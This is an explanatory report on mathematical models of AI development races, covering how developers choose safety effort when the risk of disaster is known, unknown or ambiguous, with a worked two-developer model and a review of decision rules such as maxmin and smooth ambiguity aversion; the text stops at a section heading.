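# Unknown and ambiguous disaster risk in models of AI development races

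## Race models in which the risk function is known

An AI race model is a simplified mathematical description of developers, either companies or states, competing to build a powerful AI system first. Economists have long modelled races for patents, but in an AI race haste is also dangerous. A developer that skimps on precautions is more likely to finish first, but its system is more likely to cause a disaster that ruins everybody, including its rivals. Researchers use these models to study how cautious developers remain when they compete, and whether fewer competitors, friendlier relations or a common rule would make them more cautious.

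A modeller needs a rule that connects precautions with danger. Let s stand for safety effort, which is how much speed or performance a developer gives up to make its system safer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The risk function, p(s), gives the probability of disaster at each level of effort. The survival function, q(s) = 1 − p(s), gives the probability of no disaster. In most models, developers know the risk function, so they cannot tell whether a disaster will happen, but they know how likely it is at each level of effort.

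Real developers do not know the risk function. It is largely an open question how much safety effort they would make when they don't know it, or when they can't assign a single probability to each candidate function. No published AI race model seems to include developers who are averse to this second kind of uncertainty. Related fields have studied parts of the problem, and their results are easiest to understand by comparison with models in which everyone knows the risk function.

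### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work extends or disputes. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly from the range 0 to µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first.

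The AI built by the winner of the race succeeds with probability s, which depends only on the winner's own precautions, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The risk function is therefore p(s) = 1 − s, which falls linearly from certain disaster at s = 0 to no risk at s = 1.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. When e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and when e = 1 it regards a rival's safe victory as being as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of e = 0.4, at which a firm regards a rival's victory as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

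The maximum capability µ measures how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. Safety can change a team's score by at most 1, so dropping all precautions seldom changes who wins when µ is large but can nearly decide the race when µ is small.

The predicted behaviour of the teams is a Nash equilibrium. This is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only its own. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Both going to the first shop is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the second. An equilibrium can also be bad for every player, if there is a better outcome that none of them can reach alone.

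Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Consider a team that shaves a small amount ε off its safety:

- Its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning instead of watching a rival win is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/µ.
- In one case out of n it would have won anyway, and there its system is now more likely to fail by ε. The loss is ε/n.

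Gain and loss balance at a safety level of s = µ/(en), where e is enmity and n is the number of teams. If µ/(en) is 1 or more, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise, the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose full safety, while five teams choose s = 0.4 and face a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the five teams choose s = 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent.

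More surprisingly, information about capabilities can make disaster more likely. If each team knows only its own capability x, it sets s = x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take more risk. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins. It chooses s = ∆/e, where ∆ is its lead over the runner-up, because at any higher level of safety the runner-up would gain by undercutting it. For two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1, as before, the probability of disaster is zero when nobody knows any capabilities, about 33 per cent when each team knows its own, and about 42 per cent when all are public. Private knowledge can be worse than public knowledge if µ and enmity are both low, but having no information is always safest. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a harm that comes from knowing something true.

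The teams are ignorant only of who is ahead. In all three cases they know that the probability of disaster is exactly 1 − s, so the finding that ignorance makes teams more careful does not carry over to ignorance about the danger itself. Armstrong and colleagues mention uncertainty about safety levels and outcomes only in a footnote, as one of several possible refinements. Later work on information in races, such as that of Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, has also looked at what rivals know about one another's capabilities.

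### The same assumption in 2026

Thirteen years on, the models are richer, and the developers in them still know the odds.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people over a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival. When more firms share the same pool of resources, the industry shifts towards speed and the risk rises.

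The model also has a critical market size, above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an account of the work by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but its effect on the risk of doom changes sign at the same cutoff. With few competitors, extra resources may make the race safer, since firms can then spend on safety as well as capability.

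An expected value is a sum of payoffs, each weighted by its probability, so a firm can only work out that AGI has a negative expected value if it already has a specific probability of catastrophe. The university's account describes catastrophe as possible, "however uncertain", but in the model its probability is a definite number.

In a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel and colleagues examine when it would be in the interest of two rival states to stop developing superintelligence. Each state either pauses (s = 1) or races (s = 0.85), and a race won at that level carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They base this figure on surveys of experts. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, but in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51.4 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters of that order, and an older survey found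 a cumulative 31 per cent risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes. Roussel and colleagues concede that such studies "face significant model uncertainty", but their model assumes that both states know the risk.

Roussel and colleagues measure the cost of catastrophe in multiples of the value of a safe win, and derive how high that cost must be before a state prefers to pause. This threshold depends heavily on the assumed risk of catastrophe. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with a 15 per cent risk (and the model's parameter for technological uncertainty set at 0.1), their formulas put the threshold at about 1.6 if the rival pauses and about 8.9 if the rival races. Between those values, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on trust. If the risk is instead 5 per cent, the typical extinction forecast, the first threshold rises to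 about 2.9. At 30 per cent it falls to about 0.6. Part of this change arises because a riskier race is also faster in this model. A state that did not know which of these percentages was right could not tell whether pausing was in its interest, even if it knew what its rival would do.

Other race models show similar jumps. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a single risk parameter, the probability that unsafe development wipes out a player's payoff. If players must choose between always being safe and always being unsafe, unsafe play is the only equilibrium when this probability is below 0.515, and safe play is the only equilibrium when it is above 0.921. Between those values, both are equilibria.

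Some papers vary the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that choose how much computing power to put into capability research, and reports results for a 75 per cent and a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe at full speed. Racing laboratories run a higher risk than laboratories under a common rule, both because they compete for the commercial prize and because each neglects the harm its speed does to the others. Removing the competition first closes over 90 per cent of the gap in the 75 per cent case and 69 per cent in the 25 per cent case. Gan tries both probabilities as a sensitivity check, being unsure which is right, but the laboratories in each run know the probability they face. The risk function is also known in the dynamic models. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes the hazard, the rate at which disaster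 arrives given that it has not yet happened, as "a known function", and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) ties it to how far capabilities are ahead of safety.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) is a partial exception, because its regulator must commit to a rule before learning how well safety research works. The regulator uses minimax regret, choosing the rule with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best choice in hindsight. Committing early does little harm unless safety work also advances capability. But the model has only one laboratory and represents the rival only as a deadline, so it does not cover how racing developers would react to the same ignorance.

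### A worked model with two developers

A smaller model makes it easier to see how the risk function affects the equilibrium. The model is an illustration made for this report, not a published result, and its round numbers don't describe any real laboratory.

Two developers each choose a safety effort, s₁ and s₂. The model then needs a contest success function, the rule that turns competitors' choices into their probabilities of winning. Modellers have several to choose from. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) a player's chance of winning is its own performance divided by the total performance of all players, while Roussel and colleagues use an S-shaped logistic curve. The worked model uses a straight line. Developer 1 wins with probability

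1/2 − w(s₁ − s₂)

and developer 2 wins otherwise. Economists call rules of this kind difference-form, since only the gap between the two choices matters. *Difference-Form Persuasion Contests* (2016) lists several, among them a piecewise linear one that Che and Gale studied. The number w is decisiveness: how much winning probability a developer loses for each unit of extra safety effort. With w = 0.3, a developer that makes 0.1 more effort than its rival wins 47 per cent of the time.

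The payoffs follow Armstrong and colleagues. Winning safely pays 1, a rival's safe win pays 1 − e, and disaster pays 0. The survival function, which applies to whoever wins, is

q(s) = 1 − D(1 − ks).

Here D is the baseline danger, the probability of disaster when the winner has made no safety effort. Effectiveness, k, is the share of that danger which full effort removes. Developer 1's expected payoff is then

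[1/2 − w(s₁ − s₂)] × q(s₁) + [1/2 + w(s₁ − s₂)] × (1 − e) × q(s₂).

Suppose both developers make the same effort s, and one of them considers a little more. Its system becomes safer at the rate q′(s), the slope of the survival function, but this helps only if it wins, which happens half the time. The benefit per unit of effort is q′(s)/2. The cost is a loss of w in winning probability. Each unit of that probability is worth the difference between winning safely, q(s), and seeing the rival win safely, (1 − e)q(s), which comes to e × q(s). At an equilibrium between the extremes of no effort and full effort, benefit and cost are equal:

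q′(s)/q(s) = 2we.

Developers add safety effort until the proportional improvement in the chance of survival has fallen to twice the product of decisiveness and enmity. The improvement term describes the danger, while decisiveness and enmity describe the competition. With D = k = 1 and w = 1/µ, the condition gives s = µ/(2e), the result of Armstrong and colleagues for two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's.

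For the straight-line survival function above, the condition becomes

s = 1/(2we) − (1 − D)/(Dk),

with effort stopping at 0 or 1 if the formula goes outside that range. Take D = 0.5, k = 1, w = 0.3 and e = 1. Safety effort is 0.67 and the probability of disaster is 0.17.

With these numbers, a developer's best reply to a rival's effort s₂ is 1/3 + s₂/2. If both start at full effort, each does slightly better by cutting its effort to 0.83. The best reply to 0.83 is 0.75, the best reply to 0.75 is 0.71, and so on down to the equilibrium at 0.67, where neither gains by changing its effort. Each developer's expected payoff falls from 0.50 at full effort to 0.42 at the equilibrium.

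If enmity (e) were 0.83 or lower and everything else stayed the same, both developers would stay at full effort. Bova and colleagues look for a contract that would have this effect. In their proposal, the winner gives part of its profits to good causes, which narrows the gap between winning and losing and so lowers the enmity that affects the firms' choices.

The baseline danger has an equally large effect. The table holds k = 1, w = 0.3 and e = 1 fixed and varies only D, which both developers know.

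| Baseline danger (D) | Safety effort at equilibrium | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 |

Once D is high enough for developers to make some effort, a more dangerous technology ends up safer. A higher D makes developers more cautious because each unit of effort removes more danger, and because survival is less likely at any given effort, which makes winning worth less. The probability of disaster falls all the way to zero because k is set to 1, which unrealistically assumes that full effort removes every danger. But for any positive k, as long as effort lies between 0 and 1, the probability of disaster is 1 − Dk/(2we), which falls as D rises. This caution depends on developers knowing D and responding to it.

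### Risk and ambiguity

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. He used "risk" for situations in which a decision-maker knows the probabilities of the possible outcomes but not which one will occur, and "uncertainty" for situations in which there are no probabilities to rely on. Many economists now call the second kind ambiguity, meaning uncertainty to which a decision-maker cannot attach any single probability with confidence.

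The developers in the table face risk. Two developers who know that D is 0.5 don't know whether their race will end in disaster, but they can work out the benefit of each level of safety effort. If instead one group of experts tells them D is 0.3, another says 0.6, and they have no good grounds for weighting the two opinions, they face ambiguity about the risk function. The equilibrium has no safety effort if the first group is right and full effort if the second is.

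## What developers may not know, and when an average is enough

The two groups of experts disagreed only about the baseline danger, D. A developer may also not know how effective its precautions are, k, or the background risk that they cannot change, B. The risk function may also have a threshold at some unknown level of effort, below which precautions do no good.

It matters which of these is uncertain, because the same overall chance of disaster can lead to opposite behaviour. Suppose two experts both expect a 30 per cent chance of disaster if developers make half the possible effort. The first thinks the technology is very dangerous but that precautions work (D = 0.6, k = 1). The second thinks it is less dangerous but harder to make safe (D = 0.4, k = 0.5). In the worked model, with w = 0.3 and e = 1 as before, two developers who believe the first expert make full effort, while two who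 believe the second make none.

### Four gaps in what developers know

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe range from nearly 0 to nearly 100 per cent. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99 per cent, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. People who have worked at the leading companies disagree too. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collects some of their estimates of the risk of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, gives more than 10 per cent within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives about 50 per cent with no stated time limit, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives 70 per cent within three years if there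 is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

These people are partly answering different questions, because "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some wider existential catastrophe, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out. Sources can also give different figures for the same person. That paper lists Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, at 10 to 20 per cent, while *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) lists him at about 50. But some of the disagreement is real. Field found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety and, in Growiec and Prettner's summary, that experts fall into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent.

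Language models' answers vary much less. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the same question to 241 models and got a median answer of 10 per cent, with the middle 90 per cent of answers between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The models were probably trained on much of the same text, so the similarity of their answers is weak evidence that 10 per cent is right.

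None of these figures quite measures D, which is the risk of disaster if the winner takes no precautions. Most people who give one are forecasting the risk given the precautions they expect developers to take.

There is less evidence on how well precautions work. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumed as a baseline that spending could remove at most 0.5 of the risk, then tried the full range from 0 to 1. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. Under business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With "pragmatic mitigations", the number fell to five. The experts evidently think precautions reduce risk, but k can't be calculated from these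 counts, since a risk that fell from 11 per cent to 9 counts the same as one that fell from 60 to 1.

One study comes close to giving D, k and B together. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median estimate was 0.3 per cent at baseline and 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers.

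In the worked model's terms, B is about 0.3 per cent, AI adds roughly 0.95 percentage points, and the safeguards remove about nine-tenths of that addition. These figures are judgements, not measurements. Customer screening is up to governments and DNA suppliers, so a developer acting alone would presumably have a lower k.

The background risk of catastrophe in general may be much larger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 15 per cent chance that some catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, assuming rapid AI progress by 2030. The median for an AI-related catastrophe was 10 per cent.

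The epidemic study shows how badly experts can misplace a threshold. The median expert thought the annual risk would reach 1.5 per cent, five times its starting level, once AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected AI to do this after 2030, but when the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level by April 2025. This threshold concerns what AI can do rather than how much safety effort is enough, but a developer whose system is more capable than it realises may well need more precautions than it has planned.

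### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of extinction by AI. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents of similar drivers, but no past event is much like extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids that have never hit us, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. There is no comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and they differ enormously. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the middle half of the AI experts put the risk of AI extinction by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 per cent. Among "superforecasters", people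 trained in forecasting methods, the 75th percentile was 1 per cent. Participants could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor think we couldn't trust even the forecasters with the best records. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast, but one of them never gives a probability below 1 per cent. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster scores higher under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

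This is a good reason to doubt anyone who claims to distinguish a 1 per cent risk from a one-in-a-million risk. It is a weaker reason to doubt larger estimates, because a forecaster who habitually says 50 per cent when the truth is 10 per cent will soon have a visibly bad record. The stronger objection, which applies to estimates of any size, is that skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to AI catastrophe at all.

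Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that help across a range of possible risks, and should not restrict AI development, because they think restrictions would make existential risk worse. One reader replied beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it. Another reader doubted that D is well defined, arguing that climate scientists can describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions, but AI companies work on control and reliability as part of making a product that people want.

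Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument to public policy and allow that forecasts may help companies. A company doesn't have to justify its estimate to voters, but it still has to decide how careful to be, and its estimate has no better basis than anyone else's.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, think the problem is more basic, because nobody can list the disasters that need probabilities. They propose that one team write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely each is and how much it would cost. The teams would then repeat the exercise with new stories. American insurers already do something like this for terrorism. In one official exercise, they were asked to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

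In their mathematical model, analysts who don't write such stories underestimate how often catastrophes will occur. An analyst who would notice only 60 per cent of the imagined risks without them leaves out 40 per cent of the expected losses from those risks. But the model measures this error against the underwriters' own estimates, which it assumes are right on average. Carpenter and colleagues admit that there is "no reality check" on a catastrophe that has not happened, and that their method cannot eliminate deep ambiguity. The method may give a developer a better list of candidate risk functions, but not the weight each deserves.

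Experiments can help set the weights for parts of the problem. In 2025 the organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether language models improve people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares the results with earlier forecasts. Superforecasters had been more accurate than experts in biosecurity or virology. After participants saw the results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of the risk of a human-caused outbreak covered a notably narrower range. Some of that convergence may be conformity, but the estimates converged more than they did over months of argument in the 2022 tournament.

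### The averaging result

Suppose a developer thinks the survival function is one of several candidates, q₁, q₂ and so on, and gives candidate i the probability πᵢ, however unsure it is of these probabilities. Suppose too that it maximises expected utility, so it picks the choice with the highest expected payoff.

Let W be developer 1's chance of winning. W depends on how much effort each developer makes, but not on which candidate is true. If candidate i is true, developer 1's expected payoff is

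W × qᵢ(s₁) + (1 − W)(1 − e) × qᵢ(s₂).

To allow for its uncertainty, the developer multiplies this by πᵢ and adds up over all the candidates. W and e are the same for every candidate, so they come outside the sum, which leaves

W × q̄(s₁) + (1 − W)(1 − e) × q̄(s₂), where q̄(s) = π₁q₁(s) + π₂q₂(s) + …

This is exactly the payoff in a race where everyone knows that the survival function is q̄. If the rival has the same weights, its payoff changes in the same way, so every best reply and every equilibrium is the same as in the race with a known function. Developers who don't know the risk function therefore behave as if they knew it was equal to its average. The proof works for both curved and straight functions. It also works if developers are averse to ordinary risk, because the values they place on the outcomes can already include that aversion.

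For example, suppose D is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, with k = 1, w = 0.3 and e = 1. The average survival function has D = 0.5, so both developers make an effort of 0.67, as they would if they knew that D was 0.5.

Developers who don't know D average the risk function over its possible values and then choose their effort. They don't average the efforts they would make if they knew D, which would be 0.17 if D were 0.4 and 1 if it were 0.6, giving an average of 0.58. The choice of method can make a large difference. Jones finds that the best annual spending on reducing AI risk is 15.8 per cent of GDP at his baseline values. When he draws the uncertain values at random, works out the best spending for each draw and averages the results, he gets just over 8 per cent. A government that must set one budget before it knows the values should average the risk functions (and the other unknowns)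 first and then find the best budget, so neither figure is quite right for it.

The relevant average is also the mean, not the median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers who answered one question in a 2023 survey gave extinction or similar disempowerment a median probability of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. A developer that trusted them all equally should act on a probability of 16.2 per cent.

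If both D and k are uncertain, developers need to know how they are related. Suppose D is equally likely to be 0.4 with k = 1 or 0.6 with k = 0.5. Equilibrium effort is then 0.24. Averaging D and k separately would give 0.33, which is too high because it ignores that precautions are less effective when the technology is more dangerous.

An unknown background risk that is independent of the race does not change how one level of effort compares with another, because it multiplies every survival probability by the same factor, 1 − B on average.

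Each candidate survival function can jump at a threshold even though their average rises smoothly with effort. Suppose the winning system causes a disaster with probability D if its developer's effort is below a threshold, and causes none otherwise. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, an effort of s reaches it with probability s, and the average survival function is 1 − D(1 − s). This is the worked model with k = 1. With D = 0.5, both developers choose 0.67 and the probability of disaster is 0.17. If they knew the threshold was 0.6, both would choose exactly 0.6 and there would be no disaster. Knowing it was 0.9 might not help, because there would be one equilibrium in which both choose 0.9 and another in which both choose 0. In the second, a developer that raised its effort to 0.9 alone would lose too much of its chance of winning.

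### Where the result fails

The averaging result depends on how much weight developers give each estimate. In the earlier example, one group of experts put D at 0.3 and another put it at 0.6. A developer that weights them equally should act as if D were 0.45, and if its rival does the same, both make an effort of 0.44. If both developers give two-thirds of the weight to the group with the higher estimate, effort rises to 0.67. If they give that group a quarter or less, effort is zero. If Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is right, no developer can justify choosing one of these weightings over the others.

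There are four main ways out of the result:

- Developers may have an attitude to ambiguity itself. They might judge each choice by the worst candidate they consider possible (maxmin), or average the candidates with extra weight on those in which the choice does badly (smooth ambiguity).
- The danger may compound over time. Developers can still average the chance of surviving the whole race, but they can't put the average yearly risk into the model and expect the same answer.
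- Developers may learn about the danger during the race and change their effort in response, whereas the proof has them choose once and for all.
- Developers may hold different beliefs. Each then averages with its own weights, and there is no single function that both of them act on.

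## Choosing without a single probability

A developer that can't justify any one weighting of the candidate risk functions could still pick one and use it to average them. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) point out in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* that Frank Knight expected people to do much the same, estimating a probability under uncertainty and acting on it like any other. If he was right, the averaging result covers ambiguity as well as risk.

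### Ellsberg's urns

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people behave differently. His best-known example is an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Somebody will draw one ball, and you have two choices to make:

- You can have $100 if the ball is red, or $100 if it is black.
- You can have $100 if the ball is red or yellow, or $100 if it is black or yellow.

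People typically choose red in the first case and black or yellow in the second. If they had a probability for each colour, the first choice would mean that they think red is more likely than black. A yellow ball wins either way in the second case, so the second choice would mean that they think black is more likely than red, and no single assignment of probabilities fits both choices.

These choices are attractive because their odds are known. Red wins with probability 1/3, while black's probability of winning could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Black or yellow wins with probability 2/3, while the probability for red or yellow could be anywhere from 1/3 to 1.

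The choices break the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms from which Leonard Savage derived expected utility in 1954. Under this principle, if two options pay the same in some event, the size of that payment shouldn't affect which one you prefer. Here, making both bets also pay $100 for a yellow ball reverses the preference.

Ellsberg's second example has two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually don't mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they prefer the urn with known odds. If their probabilities explained this preference, they would have to give red and black each less than an even chance in the unknown urn, which is impossible because the two chances must add up to one.

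In Ellsberg's account, people who behave this way are deliberately acting as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest. Later experiments found the same pattern in many people, but not all. A developer that treats the baseline danger this way is not averaging with any fixed weights, so the averaging result does not apply to it.

### Judging by the worst case

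Economists have proposed several rules to describe such choices, and a case from the worked model makes them easy to compare. A developer with no rival makes an effort of 0.5, with k = 1. Its chance of survival is 0.8 if D = 0.4 and 0.7 if D = 0.6. Since the payoff is 1 for survival and 0 for disaster, these are also its expected payoffs. With equal weights on the two values of D, the average is 0.75.

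In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility. They suggest that a person with too little information to form one set of probabilities considers many sets possible, and judges each option by its lowest expected payoff over all of them. If Uᵢ is the expected payoff when candidate i is true, and πᵢ is the weight on that candidate, the value of an option is

minimum over all weightings π in C of (π₁U₁ + π₂U₂ + …),

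where C is the set of weightings that the person considers possible. If the developer rules out no weighting of the two candidates, the worst one puts all the weight on D = 0.6, and the value is 0.70. If it is confident that the weight on D = 0.6 is between one-third and two-thirds, the worst weighting is two-thirds, and the value is 0.733. Maxmin is therefore less extreme than its name suggests, and how extreme it is depends on C.

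The rule explains the choices people make in the urn example. If every mix of black and yellow is possible, a bet on red is worth 1/3 of the prize and a bet on black is worth nothing. A bet on black or yellow is worth 2/3 of the prize, and a bet on red or yellow is worth 1/3.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms about preferences, of which the two most important are uncertainty aversion and certainty independence. Under uncertainty aversion, if you are indifferent between two options, tossing a coin to choose between them is at least as good as either. For example, tossing a coin to choose between betting on black and betting on yellow wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains, so it protects you against the unknown mix. Under certainty independence, mixing two options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportion, doesn't change which you prefer, because a sure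 outcome offers no such protection.

The main weakness of maxmin is that it ignores everything outside the worst case. In the urn, a bet on red or yellow is worth no more than a bet on red alone. Or suppose a new precaution would raise the developer's chance of survival from 0.8 to 0.9 if D = 0.4 and do nothing if D = 0.6. A developer that considers every weighting of the two values of D possible would place no value on the precaution.

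The result also depends heavily on which candidates the developer admits. If it added one expert who puts D at 0.99, and still allowed every weighting, the value of its system would fall from 0.70 to about 0.51, however little it trusted that expert. Experts disagree so widely about AI that the developer would have to decide whom to leave out, and maxmin has no rule for doing so.

Ellsberg suggested a milder rule. The decision-maker takes a weighted average of two expected payoffs, one under its best estimate and one under the worst estimate that still seems reasonable. The more confident it is in its best estimate, the more weight that estimate gets. With equal weights, the developer's system is worth 0.725. Machina and Siniscalchi show that this rule is a special case of maxmin with a smaller set C.

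### Mixing the worst case with the best

Alpha-maxmin allows for hope as well as fear. The value of an option is

α × (lowest expected payoff) + (1 − α) × (highest expected payoff).

An α of 1 gives maxmin, and an α of 0 describes a complete optimist. If α is 2/3 and no weighting is ruled out, the developer's system is worth (2/3 × 0.70) + (1/3 × 0.80) = 0.733.

A pure maxmin developer reached the same value by limiting the weight on D = 0.6 to between one-third and two-thirds. An observer couldn't tell from this value whether the developer was moderately pessimistic about a wide range of weightings or fully pessimistic about a narrow one. Machina and Siniscalchi give a similar example for the urn and conclude that α does not, in general, measure ambiguity aversion.

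The rule's foundations are also in doubt. Berger and Marinacci (2017), in *Model Uncertainty in Climate Change Economics*, credit a 2004 paper with deriving it from axioms, but Machina and Siniscalchi report a later finding that those axioms can hold only if α is 0 or 1. Other economists have since derived values of α between 0 and 1 in more specialised settings, such as experiments repeated indefinitely.

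### Putting extra weight on bad candidates

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published the smooth ambiguity model in 2005. It keeps a single set of weights but gives up simple averaging. The decision-maker works out the expected payoff under each candidate, puts it through a curve φ, and averages the results:

π₁φ(U₁) + π₂φ(U₂) + …

If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility. If φ flattens as payoffs rise, a loss under a bad candidate matters more than an equal gain under a good one, which makes the person ambiguity averse.

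Suppose φ is the natural logarithm and the two candidates have equal weights. The average of ln 0.8 and ln 0.7 is −0.290, which is the logarithm of 0.748. The developer therefore values its system as if its survival probability were known to be 0.748, slightly below the simple average of 0.75. The difference is small because the candidates are close together. If the survival probability were 0.9 under one candidate and 0.1 under the other, the simple average would be 0.50 and the smooth value would be 0.30.

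Millner, Dietz and Heal (2010) show in *Ambiguity and Climate Policy* that, at the best choice under this rule, the decision-maker acts as if each candidate's weight had been multiplied by the slope of φ at that candidate's expected payoff, then rescaled so the weights add up to 1. When φ is the logarithm, its slope is 1/U, so at an effort of 0.5 the weights change from 50:50 to about 53:47 in favour of D = 0.6.

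Putting extra weight on bad candidates can increase or reduce caution. In Millner and colleagues' climate model, it leads to larger emissions cuts if cuts help most under the candidates with low expected payoffs, and to smaller cuts if they help least under those candidates.

As φ becomes more sharply curved, the smooth rule approaches maxmin. A modeller can therefore vary ambiguity aversion by changing only φ. Machina and Siniscalchi consider this ease of use the model's main attraction.

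Its main weakness is that it needs the weights π, which a developer facing ambiguity has trouble providing. An observer also generally can't work out both the weights and the curve from a person's choices. Machina and Siniscalchi add that where people could bet directly on which candidate is true, as with an urn that somebody will later open, the model may describe people who are simply more risk averse about some sources of uncertainty than others.

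### Guarding against a wrong model

The macroeconomists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent took a rule from robust control, a branch of engineering concerned with systems that must work even if the engineer's model of them is somewhat wrong. The decision-maker starts with a reference weighting π that it doesn't fully trust. It then looks for the alternative weighting p that makes the following as small as possible:

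p₁U₁ + p₂U₂ + … + θ × R(p, π).

R is the relative entropy, p₁ ln(p₁/π₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/π₂) + …, which is zero when p equals π and grows as they move apart. It penalizes weightings that are far from the reference weighting π. θ sets the size of the penalty, so a low θ means little trust in the reference weighting.

With equal reference weights and θ = 0.1, the minimum is at a weight of about 0.73 on D = 0.6, and the developer's system is worth 0.738. With θ = 1, the developer trusts the reference weights much more, and the value is 0.749. As θ approaches 0, the value falls to the maxmin figure of 0.70. Berger and Marinacci note that the rule always gives the same answers as the smooth model with an exponential curve, φ(U) = −exp(−U/θ).

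Choosing θ is difficult because the evidence about D does not determine how far to distrust that evidence. The rule is also hard to distinguish from ordinary risk aversion. Machina and Siniscalchi explain that if all the odds a person faces are subjective, someone who follows this rule behaves exactly like an expected-utility maximiser who is more averse to risk. To tell the two apart, an observer would also have to see the person choose between gambles with known odds. Finally, reweighting a list of candidate risk functions does not help if the true one is not on the list, a problem that Berger and Marinacci call model misspecification.

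### Staying with the status quo

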